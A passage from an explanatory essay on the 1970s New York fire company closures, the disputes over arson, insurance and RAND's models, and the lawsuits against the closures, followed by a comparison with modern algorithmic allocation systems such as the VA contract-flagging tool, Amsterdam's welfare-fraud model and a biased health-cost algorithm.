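The Wallaces later studied what happened to the people who lost their homes. Rodrick Wallace compared drug overdose deaths across the Bronx's 62 residential health areas (groups of census tracts). From 1970 to 1973, the deaths were concentrated in the South-Central Bronx. From 1978 to 1982, the areas with the most deaths were spread over much of the borough, and the area that had ranked first was no longer in the top eighteen. Five of the nine areas with the most overdose deaths in the later period were also among the nine with the most AIDS deaths from 1980 to 1985. He concluded that the burning of the South Bronx had scattered people who injected drugs, and HIV with them, and had broken up the social networks that health workers needed to reach these people.

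Wallace used counts of deaths rather than death rates because clinics have to plan for the number of patients. Counts are less useful for showing that drug use spread. An area that loses half its residents will usually have fewer overdose deaths even if the people who stay are at greater risk, and Wallace notes that rates remained high in the emptied districts. His maps still show that the problem had become harder to reach from a single location.

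*The Coming Crisis of Public Health in the Suburbs* (Wallace and Wallace, 1993) extended the argument to the region, proposing that disease would spread from a devastated inner city along commuting routes. It showed that AIDS rates in the counties around Manhattan fell with distance from Manhattan's center. Losing a home and a neighborhood may well have damaged people's health in all these ways, but it would have done so equally if landlords or lenders had caused the loss. The research adds to the estimated harm from the destruction but provides little evidence about who or what was responsible.

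### Counting the lost housing

The most striking figure in Flood's book is that a Bronx census tract had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. New Politics' *The Fires Next Time*, a review of the book, repeats it. Wolfe looked up the tract, number 2, in the census:

| | Tract 2, 1970 | Tract 2, 1980 | Tract 173, 1970 | Tract 173, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 2,737 | 3,376 | 4,937 | 4,892 |
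| Housing units | 836 | 1,009 | 1,539 | 2,004 |
| Units in buildings from before 1959 | 671 | 607 | 1,523 | 811 |

The 836 is the number of homes, not buildings, and the tract had more homes than that by 1980. The tract is also in Soundview, outside the area usually called the South Bronx. Flood's claim is wrong for this tract, and it is unclear where he got the figure of nine.

Flood said that tract 173 was even more devastated. It also gained housing overall, because builders added 1,156 new homes while the number in its older buildings fell by 712, or 47 percent. (Wolfe's text gives larger numbers for both, which do not match her table.) The new homes would have been little comfort to families burned out of the old ones, and a net count of housing units can make a tract look healthy when it has lost nearly half its old homes.

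The Bronx's losses were enormous. The borough lost nearly 303,000 residents between 1970 and 1980. Wolfe reports that 134 of its 340 tracts had fewer housing units at the end of that decade than at the start, and that 38 had lost at least half. Wallace and Wallace write that large parts of the South-Central Bronx lost 50 to 80 percent of their housing and population, which is consistent with Wolfe's count of the worst tracts. Deborah Wallace cites a loss of about 300,000 housing units citywide, and PhillyVoice gives an estimate that 250,000 people lost their homes in the Bronx alone.

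None of these totals separates the effects of fire from those of abandonment and demolition, and many people left for other reasons. The Bronx had already lost residents in the 1950s, and about 1.3 million non-Hispanic white residents left New York between 1970 and 1980.

### Insurance and landlord arson

The historian Bench Ansfield puts most of the blame for the fires on landlords and insurers in *Born in Flames* (2025). By the 1960s, private insurers had stopped writing policies in many poor and black neighborhoods, a practice called redlining. Banks had also stopped lending there, which left owners without money for repairs. After the riots of the 1960s, Congress authorized Fair Access to Insurance Requirements (FAIR) plans to provide fire insurance to owners whom private companies had refused. New York and many other states adopted them starting in 1968.

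The plans could make a building worth more burned than standing. They often paid more than a building's market value, and they generally could not turn an owner down because of the neighborhood. The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* retells Ansfield's example of a landlord who paid $5,000 for a brownstone on Belmont Avenue and insured it for $250,000. Insurers had little reason to object, because they shared the losses and could invest the premiums. On this account, the fires ended when tenants organized, the state intervened and insurers tightened their rules, which is another explanation for the decline after 1976.

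In 1978 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found no conclusive evidence that FAIR plans encouraged arson. *The Bronx Is Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with data from 26 large cities. Buildings on the plans were already in worse neighborhoods, so simply comparing insured and uninsured buildings would have been misleading. The researchers instead used city directories to find the neighborhoods that private insurers had left between 1940 and 1967, where owners were most likely to need the plans. They then combined three comparisons: before and after 1968, neighborhoods that insurers had left against others in the same city, and states that adopted FAIR plans by 1970 against states that did not.

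As a hypothetical example, suppose that in states with early plans, the neighborhoods that insurers had left lost 400 old homes each after 1968 and other neighborhoods lost 150 each, a gap of 250. If the same gap in states without plans is 50, then 50 of the 250 probably reflects problems such neighborhoods already had, and the remaining 200 is the estimated effect of the plans.

The real estimate was a loss of 313 prewar homes per affected tract, about 30 percent of the housing there in 1950. The losses were concentrated in rental and multifamily buildings. *Decay, Abandonment, and Profits*, the Philadelphia Fed's summary of the research, adds that cities in the early-plan states had 32 percent more building fires after 1968. If that applied to New York in 1976, the plans would have caused about 13,800 of its 56,810 building fires. That exceeds the city's increase since 1969, which implies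 that without the plans, fires would have fallen below their 1969 level. That is possible, since the city was losing residents, but the plans may have caused a smaller share of fires in New York than they did on average.

This is stronger evidence than any available for the closures, because it includes places without the supposed cause. In New York, however, private insurers had withdrawn from the South Bronx and northern Brooklyn, and some of the closures affected the same areas in the same years. States without FAIR plans did not have New York's closures either, so the third comparison cannot remove the closures' effect. Some of the damage that the study attributes to insurance in New York could therefore be due to the closures.

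### What the arson figures count

Estimates of how much arson there was differ widely, mostly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Under 7 percent in the late 1970s | Flood's arson rate for New York; according to Wolfe, he does not say what it is a percentage of |
| 3,600 to 4,600 fires a year, 1972 to 1977 | New York fires that investigators looked into and found to be arson |
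| 25 to 40 percent | Chief Francis Cruthers's 1977 estimate of the share of New York building fires that were set |
| 33 percent in 1977 | Fire claims on the Illinois FAIR plan that involved arson |
| 60 percent in the early 1970s | The Massachusetts FAIR plan's estimate of its losses from arson-related claims |

The three New York figures come from Wolfe, and the other two come from Ellen and colleagues. Flood's rate, which Wolfe presents as hard to explain, is probably close to the share of building fires that investigators proved were arson. New York had nearly 51,000 building fires in 1977, and 3,600 to 4,600 confirmed arsons would be 7 to 9 percent of them. Cruthers was estimating how much arson investigators would have found if they had investigated every fire, which comes to between 12,750 and 20,400 arsons in 1977.

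Even by the higher estimate, most building fires were not arson, and that estimate includes fires set by tenants, vandals and thieves as well as landlords. Wallace and Wallace accept that landlords burned buildings but argue that the attention to arson drew money away from putting fires out. Flood also thought that landlord arson explained only a minority of the fires. But even if landlords set only one fire in ten, those fires could have destroyed far more than a tenth of the homes lost, because an arsonist who wants an insurance payout tries to destroy the building, and most kitchen fires leave it standing.

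### Fires in other cities

Other cities burned too. Wallace and Wallace list parts of Newark, Philadelphia, Washington, Detroit, Los Angeles and Miami that had similarly hollowed-out, abandoned minority neighborhoods. Ansfield writes in *FAIR plan was created to solve a different problem* that arson in Los Angeles rose by 500 percent in the second half of the 1970s. The New Republic's review gives a national estimate of 500 deaths a year and 500,000 people displaced over the decade.

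New York's closures did not remove fire companies from those cities, so this kind of destruction could happen without them. Some of those cities may have cut their own fire service, which would weaken the comparison. The closures could also still have made New York's losses worse. Testing that would require comparing cities with similar housing and insurance but different cuts to their fire departments, which the list of stricken neighborhoods does not do.

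### A comparison that could have separated the causes

Comparing neighborhoods within New York offered the best chance of telling the causes apart, because they took effect at different times and in different places. FAIR insurance became available throughout the city in 1968. The layoffs and crew reductions affected companies in every borough. The closures happened on known dates between 1972 and 1975, in only some neighborhoods. If the closures did serious harm, fires near a closed company should have become worse after it closed than fires in an equally poor, crowded and badly insured area that kept its companies.

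O'Hagan's staff had ranked similar regions by response time in 1974, so the regions that narrowly escaped a closure would have been natural candidates for the comparison. The ones chosen should not have bordered a region that lost a company, because if decay was contagious, it would have spread into them and made the closures look less harmful than they were.

The explanations also predict different sequences of events. If the closures did harm, trips to fires should lengthen within days of a closure, and the share of fires that become serious should rise over the following months. The number of fires should increase only later, as damaged buildings cause the ones around them to deteriorate. Landlord arson would raise the number of fires in heavily insured buildings whether or not a nearby firehouse had closed. Smaller crews would make fires last longer even where no company had closed.

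Much of the information needed for a local comparison existed. RAND had data on every alarm since 1962, and Wallace's maps used the hours worked by individual Bronx engine companies. But his indices of fire damage and control before and after the cuts cover the whole city, so they combine the effects of the closures with those of everything else that changed in those years. With only about thirty closures and moves to study, a local comparison might have missed a small effect, but it should have shown one large enough to empty a neighborhood.

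## Who decided, who could override the model and who could object

The mayor decided how much money to save, fire officers used RAND's formulas to look for companies the department could do without, and the commissioner issued the order, so no closure followed automatically from a model. Officials could depart from the results at several points, and after a strike in 1973 they closed at least one company for reasons unrelated to response times. There is much weaker evidence that they falsified results or meant to empty poor neighborhoods. Residents and firefighters who objected got two hurried hearings in federal court, and neither case reached a trial.

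### From the budget demand to the order

The decisions behind the December 1974 closures are the easiest to trace. Green and Kolesar write that the mayor's office was explicitly asking for closures by then. According to figures from Flood that Wolfe repeats, Beame first wanted the fire department to save $26.9 million, and O'Hagan persuaded him to accept $8.3 million. O'Hagan also told reporters he could not guarantee that the cuts would cost no lives. At the $600,000 a year that Flood gave for Engine 85, closing eight companies would save $4.8 million a year, a little over half of the reduced target.

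Much of the rest presumably came from the services O'Hagan gave up to save four other companies. Besides the two fireboats, he cut units that refilled air tanks, inspected equipment and ran mobile communications. He also ended a program that lent firefighters from slow companies to busy ones, so saving the four companies left the busiest crews with less help.

| Decision in 1974 | Who made it | What the models contributed |
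|---|---|---|
| How much to save and how many companies to close | Beame, after bargaining with O'Hagan | Nothing |
| Which auxiliary services to drop | O'Hagan, after consulting his borough commanders | Nothing |
| Which regions could lose a company | O'Hagan's staff | Average response times in similar regions |
| Which companies to close there | O'Hagan's staff | Estimated effects on distances, response times and workloads |
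| The order of November 27 | O'Hagan | Nothing |

The fourth decision left the most room for judgment. The city had about 375 companies in 21 regions, or roughly 18 per region. O'Hagan swore that his staff "carefully selected companies" within the regions they had identified, but he did not explain how they weighed a longer trip against a heavier workload. An official who wanted to protect a particular firehouse could choose another company in the same region without tampering with the model.

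According to Wolfe, RAND was not present when the department made these choices. Green and Kolesar recall that the department took the credit or let RAND take the blame, whichever suited it. Outsiders therefore had trouble knowing whom to challenge, because the analysts had only advised and the officials could cite the analysis.

### The same number of crews at noon and at nine in the evening

The city also kept the same number of companies on duty day and night. RAND's analysts wanted more in the evening, when alarms peaked, but the firefighters' union defeated every schedule they devised.

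A hypothetical district with ten fire companies on duty all day has 240 company-hours. Closing one company would leave nine at every hour, or 216 company-hours. The city could instead use those 216 hours to staff 13 companies during the eight busiest hours, in the evening, and seven during the other sixteen. Leaving aside the cost of extra vehicles, this would save as much as the closure and give the district three more companies in the evening than before.

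The department tried something like this with its tactical control units, part-time crews staffed by volunteers. But it had shut down the last of them by November 1972, just as it began removing full-time companies.

RAND met the same obstacle in its police work. Lindsay wanted a "fourth platoon," an extra shift overlapping the usual three, and RAND later worked out more flexible schedules. The police union won a court challenge, and the department eventually ran a smaller version with volunteers.

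The firefighters' union and residents of the South Bronx both opposed closures, but they had different interests in scheduling. Residents would have benefited from more crews in the evening, when they were most likely to need them, while firefighters had obvious reasons to resist working more evenings. The union could bargain over schedules and had won new companies through arbitration in 1968, but residents had no comparable way to influence these decisions.

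### Did officials bend the results?

Flood accuses O'Hagan of having "fudged the data himself" to avoid cuts in politically powerful neighborhoods. He quotes an aide who said that when O'Hagan disliked a result, he would make the staff "run it again and check, run it again and check." Wolfe replies that analysts are supposed to run a simulation many times with different inputs. The quotation could describe that legitimate testing, or it could describe improperly rerunning the model until O'Hagan liked the answer. Readers would need the successive runs and their inputs to tell which he did, and neither Flood nor Wolfe produces them.

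Flood also argues that prominent New Yorkers kept the fire companies in their own neighborhoods open. Wolfe writes that Flood gives no example, and that Elmer Chapman, the O'Hagan aide Flood cites, believes Flood misquoted him. The remaining dispute is about a few named companies.

Tom Henderson, a Bronx fire captain, said that pressure from a local politician kept Engine 89 open. Wolfe answers that Engine 89 closed on July 2, 1975, and was among the last to reopen, 17 days later. All 21 companies closed that day reopened within weeks, so political pressure is not needed to explain why Engine 89 did. But Wolfe has shown only that nobody protected it from closing in July. Henderson may have meant another occasion, and Engine 89 was not among the seven companies that closed in November.

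Her other example is Engine 267, near the beach in Queens. Assemblyman Posner wrote to Lindsay to object to its closure on November 21, 1972, 13 days after the department had announced its list. The company closed five days after he wrote, and Lindsay did not reply until February. Even a state legislator could fail to save a company once the list was public. Influence would have worked better, and left less evidence, while officers were still drawing up the list.

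A subtler charge, made in a New Politics review of Flood's book, is that RAND redesigned its models on O'Hagan's instructions so that companies in poor neighborhoods were compared only with each other. This protected the least-used companies, which the review places in comfortable parts of Queens and Staten Island and in city councilmen's neighborhoods. O'Hagan confirmed in his affidavit that the department compared only similar regions. But a company with few runs may be the only one for miles, so its survival is not in itself evidence of favoritism. The closure lists don't fit the charge very well either. Only two of the six companies disbanded in 1972 were in what the court called ghetto areas, and Queens lost two companies and Staten Island one in November 1975.

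Wolfe herself provides the clearest case of a closure made for other reasons. Flood claimed that O'Hagan took revenge for the firefighters' strike of November 1973 by closing two more second sections, including the one where the union's president, Richard Vizzini, served. Wolfe rejects the word "revenge" but confirms that the department disbanded Vizzini's unit as part of a transfer of 150 firefighters. She defends the transfer as a reasonable way to restore order after an illegal strike. The two sections may have been Engines 41-2 and 50-2 in the Bronx, both closed in 1974, though Wolfe allows for only one closure between early 1973 and late 1974. Even if O'Hagan's reasons were good, people near Vizzini's firehouse lost a company because of a labor dispute.

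Flood's similar story about Engine 85 is weaker. He wrote that O'Hagan closed it to hurt Michael Maye, an earlier union president who served in Engine 82, but Engine 85 moved four blocks and stayed busy, and Maye's own company did not move.

Green and Kolesar, who have no reason to help Flood, write that the models were influential but that "many other considerations, some overtly political," also affected the closures. They give no examples, and their remark covers several rounds of closures up to 1978. Kolesar also benefits if politicians share the blame for decisions that made his models notorious. But he worked on the project, and the remark contradicts the city's 1974 statement to a federal court that it had chosen the companies by objective analysis.

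### Benign neglect and planned shrinkage

The Wallaces make the more serious accusation that the closures were part of a deliberate policy of withdrawing services from poor black and Puerto Rican neighborhoods. They trace this policy to Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Roger Starr.

Moynihan advised President Nixon on urban affairs. His *Memorandum for the President* (January 16, 1970) is mostly about the progress of black Americans and their relations with the administration. In a passage on "social pathology," he told Nixon that New York's fire alarms had risen from 69,000 in 1956 to 240,000 in 1969, mostly in poor black neighborhoods. He blamed many of the fires on crowding but wrote that "a great many are more or less deliberately set." Two pages later he suggested that "the issue of race could benefit from a period of 'benign neglect.'"

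The phrase became notorious after The New York Times published parts of a leaked copy on March 1, 1970, according to the Nixon Foundation's *For President Nixon Actions Spoke Louder Than Words* (2013). In context, Moynihan was asking for less heated talk about race and fewer confrontations with extremists. His three other suggestions were a meeting of senior officials, more research on crime, and more recognition for working-class black moderates. He did not mention fire companies or propose cutting any service.

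Wallace and Wallace argue that, given Nixon's politics, the phrase could only have meant taking resources from poor minority neighborhoods. Their better evidence is a set of files that they say came from a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The files show that RAND's Fire Project staff corresponded extensively with Moynihan and supplied the fire data. In one attachment, RAND attributed fires in rubbish, abandoned cars and vacant buildings to people who wanted to create an incident. The Wallaces say the attachment never mentioned arson by landlords.

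This is evidence of how some of the analysts saw the people whose fires they were counting, but it does not connect the memo to a closure. Moynihan had no authority over New York's firehouses, and the city was still adding companies in 1970. Ladder 27-2 opened in the Bronx that February, a month after the memo, and two more Bronx second sections opened before the end of the year.

Inside the department, Deputy Chief Charles Kirby drew a different lesson from the same fires. In a March 1970 report he called fire "largely a social problem," by which he meant bad housing and poor sanitation. He argued that the new Bronx companies would buy time to deal with those causes, and asked for a senior fire officer to sit on every city agency concerned with housing. Flood wrote that O'Hagan rejected Kirby's ideas. Wolfe denies this, pointing to the companies that opened in 1970. By the end of 1974, however,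 all three second sections that opened in the Bronx in 1970 were gone, although one survived under another number at the same address.

Starr, who ran the city's housing agency under Beame, did propose withdrawing services, an idea he called planned shrinkage. A 1976 New York Times article, which the Wallaces quote, describes his aim as hastening "the population decline already begun" in certain neighborhoods so that the city could concentrate later cutbacks there. He thought the alternative was to keep thinning out police, fire and subway service everywhere. In *Making New York Smaller*, Starr answered critics who feared for the poor by arguing that the poor needed city services most and would suffer most if the city wasted its money.

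Planned shrinkage is hard to blame for the main closures because, by the Wallaces' own account, Starr's ideas became policy only in 1976, after the rounds of 1972, 1974 and 1975. They argue that the earlier cuts were the same policy in practice, and that Starr had held these views since the 1960s. They also quote the city's 1969 master plan, in which planners expected two thirds to three quarters of the homes in a South Bronx district to empty within five years. The planners saw this as an opportunity to clear land for industry.

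The plan shows that city officials were ready to use the South Bronx's decline before the closures began. But if they had chosen which fire companies to close in order to clear the area, we would expect the Bronx to have lost more companies than other boroughs. Its only lasting closures on record from 1972 to 1975 were three second sections, and one of those may have closed because of the strike. Engine 88-2's move to Throgs Neck fits the theory better, as do cuts after 1976. No known document links Starr or Moynihan to the choice of any particular company.

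Flood dismisses the idea of a racist plot as a conspiracy theory. New Politics objects that race could matter without a plot, because officials tolerated an emergency in the South Bronx that they would not have tolerated elsewhere. In Gothamist's *How Bankers & Technocrats Used The 1975 Fiscal Crisis To Permanently Reshape NYC*, a historian of the fiscal crisis similarly says that decision-makers did not set out to hurt poor or minority communities but implicitly blamed them for the city's troubles. This explanation is more plausible than a plan to burn the Bronx, but much harder to test against any one closure.

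### Maye v. Lindsay

The people who sued the city did not need direct proof that it had acted in bad faith. Earlier in 1972, the federal appeals court for New York had said in *Beal v. Lindsay* that serious and continued discrimination in municipal services violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection even without such proof. The court had also said that a city met its duty if it made an equal effort, whether or not the results were equal.

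Maye and a group of residents from all five boroughs sued on Friday, November 17, 1972, nine days after Lowery had announced his plan. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the city until a trial. To get one, they had to show that they would probably win the case and that waiting would do them irreparable harm. The two sides filed briefs on Monday and argued on Tuesday. Stewart (1972), in *Maye v. Lindsay*, ruled on Wednesday, the day the plan was to take effect.

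The plaintiffs had a sworn statement from Edward McAniff, a former chief of the department, and statistics showing that poor areas had more fires. Stewart found that most of this evidence concerned whether fire protection was already inadequate, which was not yet at issue. He wanted to know what the thirteen changes would do, and he called the data on that "sparse." RAND's analysts could not have told him either, since they admitted that nobody knew how much harm a slower response did. Because the plaintiffs had the burden of proof, the lack of evidence counted against them.

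Stewart accepted Lowery's sworn statement that stopping the plan so late would "wreak havoc" in the department. He also reasoned that the city would lose no strength overall, because the firefighters and engines would go to other companies. But Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant were to lose 7 percent of their engine companies. The whole city was disbanding six, about 3 percent if engine companies made up half of its 377 fire companies. Stewart did not make this comparison. It would have supported the plaintiffs, although those areas also had engine companies closer together than most.

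Stewart refused the injunction but found that the plaintiffs had raised a "substantial question on the merits." He wrote that the court would insist on a speedy resolution, but none came. According to Wolfe, the plaintiffs pursued the case until June 1973, and it was then inactive until both sides agreed to end it. The court dismissed it in May 1974. Stewart did not mention RAND in his opinion, so his ruling was not an endorsement of its models.

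### Towns v. Beame

The models mattered much more two years later. O'Hagan's order of November 27, 1974, was to take effect at 9 a.m. on Saturday, December 14. The plaintiffs asked for an injunction on December 11. Judge Cannella of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York heard evidence on December 12 and 13 and ruled on the second day. Census material reached his chambers at 2 p.m. that day.

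Cannella held that fire protection was not a fundamental constitutional right, so the city did not have to meet the strictest legal standard. The plaintiffs first had to show that the closures had an unequal effect on a racial minority. This is now called a disparate impact claim. It alleges that a rule burdens one group more heavily than others, even if the rule does not mention the group and whatever the intent. If the plaintiffs succeeded, the city had to show that it had used racially neutral criteria and procedures. The city would have needed a compelling reason for the closures only if it failed to show this.

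The plaintiffs' evidence on who lived near the eight companies came from a former deputy fire chief, a fire lieutenant and a state assemblyman, none of whom was a demographer. Cannella doubted their figures but assumed for the sake of argument that seven of the eight areas were mainly minority, which was enough to require the city to respond.

The city answered with testimony from Chief Homer Bishop, O'Hagan's affidavit and several RAND reports. Cannella found that the city had relied "solely" on neutral, scientific data. He wrote that the location of the closures was "a fortuitous circumstance resulting from the application of the empirical data at hand."

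He had good grounds for part of this. O'Hagan's method did not use race, and the city had worked it out before the suit, so it was not invented as a defense. But "fortuitous" was the wrong word, because anyone who knew how the department had expanded in the 1960s could have predicted roughly which neighborhoods a search for unusually short response times would find. Such a search tended to find places where the department had added second sections, mostly poor minority neighborhoods, and probably half of the eight companies were second sections.

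"Solely" was also too strong, because O'Hagan's officers picked the companies themselves once they had the regions. Cannella described the RAND reports as independently prepared, but Bishop, the city's main witness, had co-written *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*.

Cannella credited the plan with both equalizing fire protection and minimizing the risk to life and property. Those aims can call for opposite closures, as the example of districts A and B showed, but nobody seems to have pointed this out to him.

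The judge denied the injunction and refused to delay the closures for an appeal. This left the plaintiffs less than nineteen hours to find an appeals judge. They kept the suit going until February 1975 and formally dropped it in December 1976, six months after the Supreme Court had ruled that an unequal effect alone does not violate the equal protection clause.

No court ever decided whether the closures were discriminatory or whether the models were sound. As Wolfe, a defender of the closures, explains, the judges had only refused to stop the closures in advance, and the plaintiffs could still have proved their case at trial. Green and Kolesar write that strong analysis helped to defeat the lawsuits, and Flood wrote that testimony from O'Hagan and RAND "won the day," but both accounts make the rulings sound more final than they were.

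### What the plaintiffs would have needed

The census evidence was the easiest gap to fill. Cannella had to guess the racial makeup of each company's response area, but a demographer with a map of those areas could have counted the residents by race in a few days.

To contest the model, the plaintiffs would have needed the department's inputs as well as RAND's method. The method was not secret, since RAND had published its main formulas and the Wallaces had obtained its fire reports in 1973. But the plaintiffs lacked the inputs: how the department had sorted the city into regions, how many fires and free companies each region had, and which hours went into the averages. They also needed the setting that determined how far the allocation program favored equal response times over the shortest total travel time. With those inputs and a copy of the program, an expert could have rerun the search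 for about twenty cents per run.

Such an expert could have suggested some awkward questions for Bishop, such as whether the same regions still had companies to spare on a summer evening, and whether the list would have changed if the department had counted the extra minutes at every fire as well as comparing averages. Another was which companies came next on the list and why the officers had passed over them. If small changes in the settings had moved several closures to other neighborhoods, Cannella would have found it hard to treat the list as if it followed directly from the data.

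The plaintiffs might still have lost. Cannella wrote that it was not his job to judge the wisdom of the city's choices, and a rule that equalizes response times is racially neutral even if another rule would save more lives. The plaintiffs would have had a stronger case if they had shown that the department knew which neighborhoods its rule would hurt and had another way to save the same money. To show this, they would have needed internal memos as well as data, and the power to demand documents before a trial.

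Above all, the objectors needed time, and they had only sixteen days between O'Hagan's order and the ruling. RAND's team had taken months just to clean up the alarm records, and the Wallaces did not publish their first long critique until 1977, after both suits had ended.

A judge can provide some of that time by stopping the closures first. About thirty years later, when Philadelphia planned to close fire companies, Judge William Manfredi issued a temporary restraining order and scheduled a hearing for the following week, as Firehouse's *Judge Blocks Philadelphia Fire House Closings* reports. The firefighters' union argued that the city had not negotiated and that the effect on response times needed study.

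Objectors in New York later tried arguments that did not depend on race. In *Matter of Markowitz v Bloomberg* (2003), elected officials claimed that the city had given inadequate notice of its closures and had chosen them arbitrarily. Notice is of limited use without the data, however. The department named three criteria for the closures it proposed in 2011. Although it had not fully defined them, Thomson could test them against data on the city's fires and publish her objections.

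## AI systems that allocate public resources now, compared with the 1970s models

A fire officer could check RAND's formulas with a desk calculator, using a region's area, number of fire companies and alarm rate to calculate a travel time. An allocation system is any formula, model or AI system that ranks, recommends or decides who gets a limited public resource. Many of the allocation systems that governments use today, by contrast, learn their rules from old records, and they often rank individual people instead of districts. Some are language models that read documents and recommend what to cut.

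A model trained on records can find patterns that no analyst thought of. Researchers at NYU's Tandon School of Engineering modeled ambulance speeds and found that ambulances moved slightly faster on streets with unprotected bike lanes, possibly because the lanes gave them room to get around stopped traffic. But records also reflect the habits of the people who made them, and a model learns those too. The square-root law came mostly from geometry, so old decisions about where to put firehouses could distort the numbers the department fed into it, but not the law itself.

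Ranking individuals can direct help to a poor household in a rich district, which RAND's regional averages could not do. But it also makes mistakes harder to notice. People who lose their fire company can see the empty firehouse, talk to their neighbors and sue, as New Yorkers did in 1972 and 1974, while someone with a low score usually doesn't know what scores other people got.

The older models also left more for officials to do. Rider's program could not evaluate specific locations, according to RAND's guide for city officials, *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies*. Officers therefore had to pick the companies themselves. A current system can identify individual people or contracts, which saves work but makes it easier for officials to approve a list without thinking about it.

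### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had at least 76,000 contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office then under Elon Musk, assigned the VA review to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. He started on March 17 and finished the first version of a tool for flagging contracts on his second day. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and showed them to half a dozen experts, who all thought the code was flawed.

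The tool gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model first extracted details such as the contract's total value. On a second pass through the same text, it classified the contract as either "munchable," Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel, or not munchable. He instructed it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag work that the VA's own staff could easily do.

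Some of the results were clearly wrong. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct values were in a public database. It flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from patient care. In another case, ProPublica found that the model had flagged a contract despite marking every detail of it "not found." That contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely.

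Lavingia blamed some of this on the older model he had to use because the VA already had a contract for it. Other models could take in more than fifty times as much text. A better model would probably have got the dollar amounts right and read the page about ceiling lifts. But it would still have had to guess what counted as direct patient care, because the instructions did not define it well. O'Hagan's 1974 search for "disproportionately" low response times was similarly vague. A better model would also have had to guess whether the VA had anyone to take over the work. The tool flagged more than 500 contracts as work that staff could do, while the VA was under a hiring freeze.

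ProPublica also noticed that the instructions' corrections of earlier mistakes dealt only with contracts the tool had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that it was "not being aggressive enough." If people correct a tool only when it cuts too little, it will end up cutting too much, however good the model is. Flood made a similar accusation against O'Hagan, but nobody has produced the successive model runs that would settle it. Outsiders could read the corrections to Lavingia's tool because he published his instructions.

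The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica confirmed that the VA had canceled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in all. It said its experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and Lavingia said VA staff had corrected the false dollar amounts. The reviewers might have canceled the two dozen contracts without the tool, so its influence is uncertain. VA employees told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions. ProPublica later reported that two senators had asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

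In *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, Brian Chen (2025) argued that DOGE's cuts were political choices presented as objective analysis. The instructions support his argument because they include a preference for in-house work, which has nothing to do with whether a contract is wasteful. The Berkman Klein Center's *DOGE Plan to Push AI Across the US Federal Government* (2025) quotes Ben Green, another critic of DOGE, complaining of engineers who enter government with "swashbuckling confidence." That description fits a two-day project better than RAND's, which took years and still could not show how much harm a closure would do.

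### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam took far more care. It wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find more incorrect applications among those it did, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Its model, Smart Check, calculated a risk score for each application from 15 pieces of information, not including the applicant's gender or race. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a kind of model that lets staff see how much each piece of information added to a score.

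In response to a public records request, the city released the code and later ran tests for the journalists behind Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The results for the first version depend heavily on which measure of fairness is used:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
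| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests a bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in this data and 47 percent of the Dutch ones were worth investigating. When two groups differ like this, an imperfect model generally cannot have equal results for both on all these measures at once. The difference may not have been real, because the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

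Amsterdam openly chose to equalize the second measure, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and explained its choice. This was a choice between values, like the one between equal response times and the shortest total travel time in the example of districts A and B.

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the old cases used in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants' cases that were worth investigating and to non-Western applicants' cases with nothing wrong, and less weight to the others. In a test on past applications, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But when the city tried the model on all incoming applications for about three months in 2023, the bias came back in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. Investigations mostly increased, and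 they were barely more likely than before to find a problem. The city shelved the project that November. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025), published in *MIT Technology Review*, describes the project.

The model greatly overestimated how many welfare recipients were worth investigating because more than half of its training cases were labeled that way, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. It is much less clear why the bias reversed.

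Unlike New York with its fire companies, Amsterdam set a target for its model, tested it on real cases, and stopped when the model missed the target. The city had also described the pilot in the Dutch government's algorithm register. But the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two over the same months. Earlier checks had found that the caseworkers were biased too, wrongly investigating women more often than men, so dropping the model did not give applicants a fair process. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

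### Health costs as a proxy for illness

The best-known case of a bad proxy in a learned system is a commercial model that helped American hospitals choose patients for a program of extra care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined this model. The program was for people with complex health needs, but the model, which did not use race as an input, predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

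Hospitals and insurers had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the model gave black patients lower scores than their health warranted. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise black patients' share of those selected from 18 to 47 percent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent.

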